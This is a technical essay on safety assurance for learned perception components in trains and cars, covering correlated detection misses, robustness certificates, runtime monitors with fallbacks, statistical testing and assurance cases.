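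### Fifteen misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, and a collision requires 15 consecutive misses, or half a second of video at 30 frames a second. If misses are independent, the probability of missing all 15 critical frames is (10⁻⁴)¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶⁰ per approach. If a miss always lasts for the whole approach, the probability is 10⁻⁴, even though the error rate per frame is the same.

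Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. Let p be the probability of missing any one frame and q the probability of missing a frame after missing the previous one. If the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the previous frame, the probability of missing all 15 is p · q¹⁴.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Probability of missing all 15 frames |
|---|---|
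| 0.0001 (independent) | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 (persistent) | 10⁻⁴ |

Even a few persistent failures can largely determine how often a detector misses an obstacle completely. Suppose that misses are independent between frames except in one approach in a million, when the detector misses the obstacle in every frame. This exception raises the average miss rate per frame by only 1 per cent, from 0.0001 to 0.000101, which few tests would detect. But it raises the probability of missing the obstacle in all 15 frames from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁶.

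The cause of an error often indicates which figure is more realistic. In an example from Salay and colleagues, rain or snow disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car. They treat these errors as independent because the drops or flakes differ from frame to frame. If the car's reflective surface causes the errors instead, they recur in every frame. But heavy rain can hide an object for several seconds, so an assessor should check for independence even when rain or snow causes the errors.

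A robustness certificate does not provide q. Random sampling usually applies a new perturbation to each test image, whereas a scratch on the lens, one of the disturbances in Levy and Perl's braking case, persists from frame to frame. Worst-case certificates could rule out a run of misses if they covered every frame of the approach, with a correct output and a large enough ε for each. They do not show whether errors cluster in uncertified frames.

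The figure of 15 is realistic. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The tracker keeps objects from earlier frames, which protects the car from brief detection errors, but it loses an object after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the same pattern in a simulation of a car following another vehicle. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

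Assessors can test sequences of images instead of single images. The SMIRK safety case allows the detector to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also requires that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the detector misses any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. A detector with a 7 per cent miss rate would fail about 4 per cent of sequences if its misses were independent, and 7 per cent if each miss lasted a whole sequence. To fail no more than 1 per cent, it would need a miss rate of at most about 3.3 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. The sequence requirement is therefore stricter, but at ten images per second each sequence covers only half a second, so the test cannot show whether a miss lasts longer.

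### From a target per hour to a target per frame

Authorities usually set failure limits per hour, whereas assessors normally test individual frames. At 30 frames a second, a detector processes 108,000 frames an hour. If a single wrong frame can cause the hazard, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame.

Levy and Perl skip this conversion in their braking case. They set the target at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour but issue the certificate if the probability that a perturbation causes a misclassification is at most 10⁻⁹. If that probability applied to every frame and one misclassified frame were enough to cause the hazard, the hazard rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 108,000 times the target and equals one hazard every 9,300 hours.

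Dividing by the number of frames can also make the requirement far too strict. The permitted error rate depends on how many misses it takes to cause the hazard, how long misses last and how often an obstacle appears. The table shows the error rate that the same target of 10⁻⁹ per hour permits under different assumptions.

| What causes the hazard | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Any single wrong frame | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame |
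| 15 independent misses in a row, obstacle always in view | 0.12 per frame |
| A miss that lasts the whole approach, one approach per hour | 10⁻⁹ per approach |
| A miss that lasts the whole approach, one approach per 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ per approach |

The permitted miss rate per frame thus ranges from 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ to roughly one in eight. An assessor who cannot justify independence should set the limit per approach, test complete approaches and count those in which the detector fails for too long. Each test takes more effort, but this method measures the event that matters and does not require an estimate of q.

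### Retraining can change the margin

A retrained component needs a new certificate, and Le and Cao's experiments with random seeds indicate how much the margins can change. Besides their ten digit classifiers, they trained ten networks to recognise frost in images of the Martian surface, again changing only the seed. They stopped training once accuracy reached 99.4 per cent for digits or 84 per cent for frost, then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify each network on 100 test images.

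| Task | ε (L∞) | Images certified, average | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.06 points for digits and 0.2 points for frost. Among the digit networks, the gap between the highest and lowest certified shares reached 83 points.

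Part of this spread may come from the verifier. Le and Cao gave it five minutes per image and counted an image as certified only if the proof finished in that time. A network with a low certified share could be as robust as the others but harder to verify. An operator would still lack a certificate for the unproven images, but the spread does not directly measure how often the networks would fail.

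Le and Cao also compared their results with eleven papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness without giving confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the highest standard deviation in either task. The comparison is rough because the papers used other networks and data, and because for frost Le and Cao tested the highest of six standard deviations, which makes the difference look more significant than it is. Still, it shows that a five-point gain a supplier reports from one training run may come from a lucky random seed.

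A supplier might train several networks from different random seeds and keep the one with the highest certified share. Le and Cao call this unsound. They tested whether a seed's advantage carries over to other images by comparing each network's results on two halves of the 100 images. For digits, the correlation between halves was at least 97 per cent, so the best network on one half would probably do well on the other. For frost, it fell as low as 31 per cent. But each half contained only 50 images, so chance could shift a network's share by several points, about as much as most of the frost networks differed from one another.

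If a supplier tests ten networks on the same images and picks the one with the highest certified share, meaning the share of images on which the network is proven robust, that figure will look better than it is. The supplier should therefore measure the share again on fresh images. The proofs about the chosen network remain valid regardless of how the supplier chose it.

The digit results suggest that two versions could easily differ by 30 points in their certified share if an update starts from new random weights. An update that starts from the old weights may change the margins less, but Le and Cao did not test this. Their networks were tiny compared with an obstacle detector, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown.

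### What a certificate contributes

A certificate gives the supplier and the assessor a precise claim to test. "The detector is robust to sensor noise" is too vague to refute, but a single counterexample would refute "No change of up to ε makes the detector lose the obstacle in these 10,000 images." An outsider can also repeat the sampling behind a certificate. Levy and Perl count this as an advantage over process documents, which do not predict how the system will behave.

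In Salay and colleagues' safety case, a new component changes only the error rates measured on frames, while the list of hazards and the frequency of each scenario usually stay the same. To look for what an update has broken, the assessor should repeat the same tests on the same images and compare the versions image by image. An update that raises the number of certified images from 8,000 to 8,100 may have lost 600 of the old ones and gained 700 others, and the lost 600 might all show people in dark clothing. Some of the test images should also be new to the supplier.

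A worst-case certificate can also rule out one cause of failure. Suppose a detector recognises a person in one frame but misses them in the next. If the two frames differ by less than the first frame's certified margin, the component cannot have behaved as certified, and investigators should look for a false certificate or a fault in the installed software or hardware. If the frames differ by more than the margin, the certificate does not explain the failure, but it still rules out sensor noise as the sole cause if that noise never exceeds the margin. Investigators can then concentrate on what else changed in the scene.

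## Building the safety argument around the component

Engineers rarely rely on a learned component alone to keep a train or an aircraft safe. They restrict where it operates, add simpler parts to catch its failures, and collect evidence once it is in service. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, then sets out how the robustness certificate fits with the rest of the evidence.

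### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

In the Simplex architecture, a component that nobody has fully verified works under the supervision of a simpler, verified one. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work, traces the idea to 2001 and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts: a primary controller, a backup controller, a safety monitor and a switch. On a driverless train, they might work as follows:

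1. The learned detector reports a clear track, and the primary controller proposes to hold the present speed.
2. The backup controller prepares its own command, which is to brake.
3. The monitor checks that conditions are within the ODD, that the detector's output is plausible and that the train could still stop in time after carrying out the proposed command.
4. If every check passes, the switch sends the proposed command to the train. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.
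5. The backup keeps control until the train has stopped and the control centre releases it.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. A train shunting at 40 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs 62 metres to stop. If the monitor runs once a second and the brakes take two seconds to respond, the train may cover another 33 metres before it starts to slow. The switch to the backup must therefore happen at least 95 metres before the obstacle, and even a correct alarm at 80 metres comes too late.

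*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also describes shielding, an alternative to switching that blocks or corrects individual unsafe commands and leaves the learned controller running. The clamp on the learned grid controller described earlier is a simple shield.

The aviation standard for this arrangement is ASTM F3269, which covers aircraft systems containing functions too complex to verify in the usual way. A safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions bound the behaviour of the complex function. The applicant can then concentrate the most rigorous work on these simpler parts.

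Engineers disagree about whether the backup needs the same rigour. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Its system accepts a command only after checking that a safe sequence of further commands could follow it. If the check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

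The check suits a bought-in component because it uses no information from inside either controller, but it needs a trustworthy model of how the aircraft moves and enough computing power to finish at every step.

### How much a monitor can reduce the failure rate

Suppose a train meets an obstacle every 100 hours and its detector misses 1 per cent of them, the target that safe.trAIn chose. The detector then fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, the combined rate is

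10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is the strict end of SIL 2. The fallback must also work. If it fails once in every 1,000 times that the monitor calls on it, the total doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The multiplication assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the detector fails. Suppose 1 per cent of the detector's misses happen in fog so thick that the monitor always misses the obstacle too. Leaving the fallback aside, the combined rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, eleven times as high.

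Independence also determines how much testing the monitor saves. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole system takes 46 million failure-free hours at 99 per cent confidence. Testing the parts separately takes 46,000 hours for the detector and 4,603 dangerous situations for the monitor, but those situations have to resemble the ones in which the detector fails. The detector fails once in 10,000 hours, so collecting 4,603 genuine failures would also take 46 million hours. Testers therefore have to provoke failures, with simulated fog or staged obstacles, and argue that these resemble the genuine ones.

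The monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss a large share of dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat a monitor as a classifier that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms, an accuracy of 99.992 per cent. If only 200 of those decisions required an intervention, the monitor missed 1 per cent of them, and its true miss rate, by the exact binomial bound, could be as high as about 4 per cent, forty times the rate assumed in the train example.

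Making the monitor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks would stop the train about every three hours.

### What monitors find hard to detect

Some limits of an operational design domain are easy to check. A satellite receiver can establish whether a vehicle is on an approved route, and a clock gives the time of day. Detecting fog or an unfamiliar object usually requires another learned component, which has its own errors.

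The National Academies explain that novelty detectors fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its task, so it may not distinguish objects that differ in other features. For example, if every vehicle in the training pictures had roughly the same height, the network might not register an unusually low one as new. Engineers can measure the miss rate by holding back some kinds of object during training and counting how many of them the detector misses. That rate applies in service only if the held-back kinds are representative of the new objects the system will encounter, which nobody can confirm in advance.

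Monitors can also miss much simpler faults, such as the constant sensor offset in Scholz and colleagues' motor study.

Independent channels can reduce dependence on any one detector. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for automated vehicles, in which one channel drives, a second checks the first channel's outputs and a third can bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk state. Identical copies of a channel would add little protection against design faults. According to *GURU*, software faults shared by every copy have been the main cause of joint failures in operating experience with digital systems in nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs.

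Components with different designs can fail together. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates aviation requires, because observing enough joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system. An assessor therefore has to argue from what causes each component to fail. Darkness affects a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) differently, but snow packed over them blinds both.

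### The human operator as a safeguard

An operator is a useful addition to an automatic monitor because a person can notice things that no engineer listed. The operator's value depends heavily on how much time they have. In a control room, engineers can check a switching plan the day before they use it. But a train at 160 km/h covers 220 metres in the five seconds a remote operator might need to look at the screen and react.

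People find it hard to stay attentive when failures are rare. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. At the false-alarm rate in the train example, an operator would see about 3,600 false alarms for every dangerous miss by the detector, and might reasonably come to expect the next alarm to be false.

An operator is also not fully independent of the component. A remote operator watching the detector's camera image loses sight of the track in the same fog as the detector. Operators who catch nine out of ten dangerous failures reduce the rate tenfold only if the failures they miss are not the kind the monitor also misses. An assessor should measure this with staged failures during ordinary shifts, when operators do not expect a test.

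Counts of human interventions are weak evidence of safety. In automated cars, an intervention is called a disengagement when the human driver takes over from the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements, although it can help with planning. The number may fall because the car has improved or because its driver has become less watchful.

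Zheng and colleagues want the system to show operators why it intervened, which assumption failed and whether the safe controller has taken over. They list this as a research topic, along with ways to predict a handover before it becomes urgent.

### The limits of failure-free operation

Each hour in service adds evidence about how the component, monitor, fallback and operator work together, but this evidence accumulates slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies continuously would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

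Finding and fixing faults along the way does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs to extrapolate the improvement after each repair. For one program, the trend would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less. In one set of test data, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which only further operation can reveal.

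Testing is more feasible for components that make decisions rarely and run quickly in tests. Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 months of testing for a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test. At the same test speed, a grid classifier that runs every 15 minutes would need about 127 years on one computer, or seven weeks on 1,000. The simulated grid states would have to match those in service, and the simulator would have to supply the correct answers at that speed.

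According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

For road vehicles, the best-known calculation of how much test driving a safety claim needs was published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars have a fatality rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a fatality, or about twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. A larger total helps only if the software stays the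 same, because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, tests count towards a reliability claim only for the version tested.

### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's method does not use what is known about a car before it drives. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge but requires only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure probability per mile is at most p₀." Many probability distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the result.

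With no failures in n miles, the worst case puts all the assessor's belief exactly at p₀ and all the doubt just above p_max. If θ is the prior confidence, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p_max is then at least

θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p_max)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set p₀ to one hundredth of the human fatality rate and p_max to the full rate. The table gives the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence. The last two rows cover cases where the software version or the city changes after 69 million fatality-free miles.

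| What the assessor knows | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance (RAND's method) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the car meets p₀ | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the car meets p₀ | 476 million |
| 99% confident that the new version is no worse | 19 million more |
| 80% confident that the new version is no worse | 170 million more |

The 90 per cent needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A verified fallback thus helps prevent accidents and also shortens the testing.

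Even with prior knowledge, the strictest targets are impractical to demonstrate through operation. For the train's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ still needs 27 million failure-free hours to reach 99 per cent confidence, compared with 46 million without that knowledge. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than p₀, because the prior statement does not cover lower rates.

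A single fatality greatly increases the mileage this method requires. For a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the 90 per cent prior requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. The requirement rises because, after a death, the worst case places the assessor's prior belief on a nearly perfect car, which the death almost rules out.

Salako and Muhammad show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Determining the type may require investigation. For example, if a monitor triggers the brakes and no accident follows, investigators have to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

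### Reusing evidence after a change

In the table's last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from a fresh start, because the assessor had strong prior confidence that the old version met p₀ but only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. For a retrained network, even 80 per cent may be hard to justify, given how much Le and Cao's networks differed when only the random seed changed.

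A change of season is easier to assess than a change of software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and continues into spring and summer. In its example, adverse scenarios fall from 14 to 9 per cent of the total, and this drop is used to justify 90 per cent confidence that the new season is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

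Operators can also expand deployment in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. The tests cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they might support one for a small fleet over six months. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. The first passengers still bear some risk, since they fly when there is the least evidence.

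### An assurance case for the obstacle detector

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. Engineers can choose these claims by starting from the known weaknesses of AI, as the safe.trAIn project did. Schnitzer and colleagues turn each weakness into goals and set yes-or-no requirements for each goal.

When a detector is trained on synthetic images, one goal is for it to perform about equally well on real and simulated images, and another is for its neurons to respond similarly to both. The buyer of a sealed detector can test only the first, so the safety case would have to include either evidence from the supplier for the second or an explanation of why the first is enough.

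The table outlines a safety case for the train in the earlier example. The case's main claim is that missed obstacles create a hazard at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1% of obstacles | 459 complete approaches without a miss | The tests match the operational profile | Log weather, light and obstacles |
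| Small disturbances do not make it lose an obstacle | Robustness certificate, with certified accuracy | Sensor noise stays within ε | Measure noise and slow the train if it is too high |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the detector's failures | 4,603 provoked failures without a miss | Provoked failures resemble real ones | Investigate every disagreement between detector and monitor |
| The fallback stops the train in time | Conventional verification and brake tests | The rails give enough grip | Reduce speed on slippery track |
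| The train runs the assessed version | Tests on the installed hardware | Nobody has changed the software | Compare its digital fingerprint at start-up |

The certificate supports only one row, and the safety case relies on the monitor to check the certificate's main assumption. The monitor cannot measure how far the camera's image is from a noise-free one, because no noise-free image exists in service. It needs a substitute, such as the variation between successive images while the train stands still, or the readings from covered pixels that should be black. Neither would reveal a raindrop on the lens, which needs a separate check.

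The certificate also supports the main claim indirectly. The failure rate is calculated from the test approaches, the monitor and the fallback. The certificate makes it less likely that the 459 approaches succeeded only because the sensor noise was favourable. Without the certificate, the calculation would still give 10⁻⁷, but there would be less reason to trust the first row.

### Keeping the case up to date

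Assurance cases usually describe a system as it was at approval. Zheng and colleagues propose "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence gathered in service can strengthen, weaken or invalidate each claim. For this to work, the case has to record the evidence for each claim and the assumptions that evidence depends on.

If the train's logs show that noise exceeds ε on 2 per cent of nights, the certificate remains valid but doesn't cover those nights. The operator might then lower the speed limit in the dark until the supplier provides a wider margin. If the detector misses 12 obstacles in its first 500 approaches, the record refutes the 1 per cent claim at 99 per cent confidence, and the main claim loses its support.

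Zheng and colleagues hope engineers could also replace a component without reassessing everything. If the new version meets the same requirements at its interfaces, engineers would need to renew only the evidence about that component. For the train, the brake tests would still be valid after a change of detector, but the new detector would need its own certificate and new test approaches. The monitor's tests would need repeating too, because the new detector may fail in situations that the old one handled well.

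The proposal is a research agenda and does not include a trial on a certified system. According to the proposal, principled rules for updating the evidence still need to be developed. These rules would have to resolve a conflict between improving a component and proving it safe. The National Academies want operators to collect novel cases and retrain their components as they encounter them, but each retraining makes the service record weaker evidence about the software now running. An operator could reduce the conflict by releasing updates rarely and first running each new version alongside the old one without letting it control the train.
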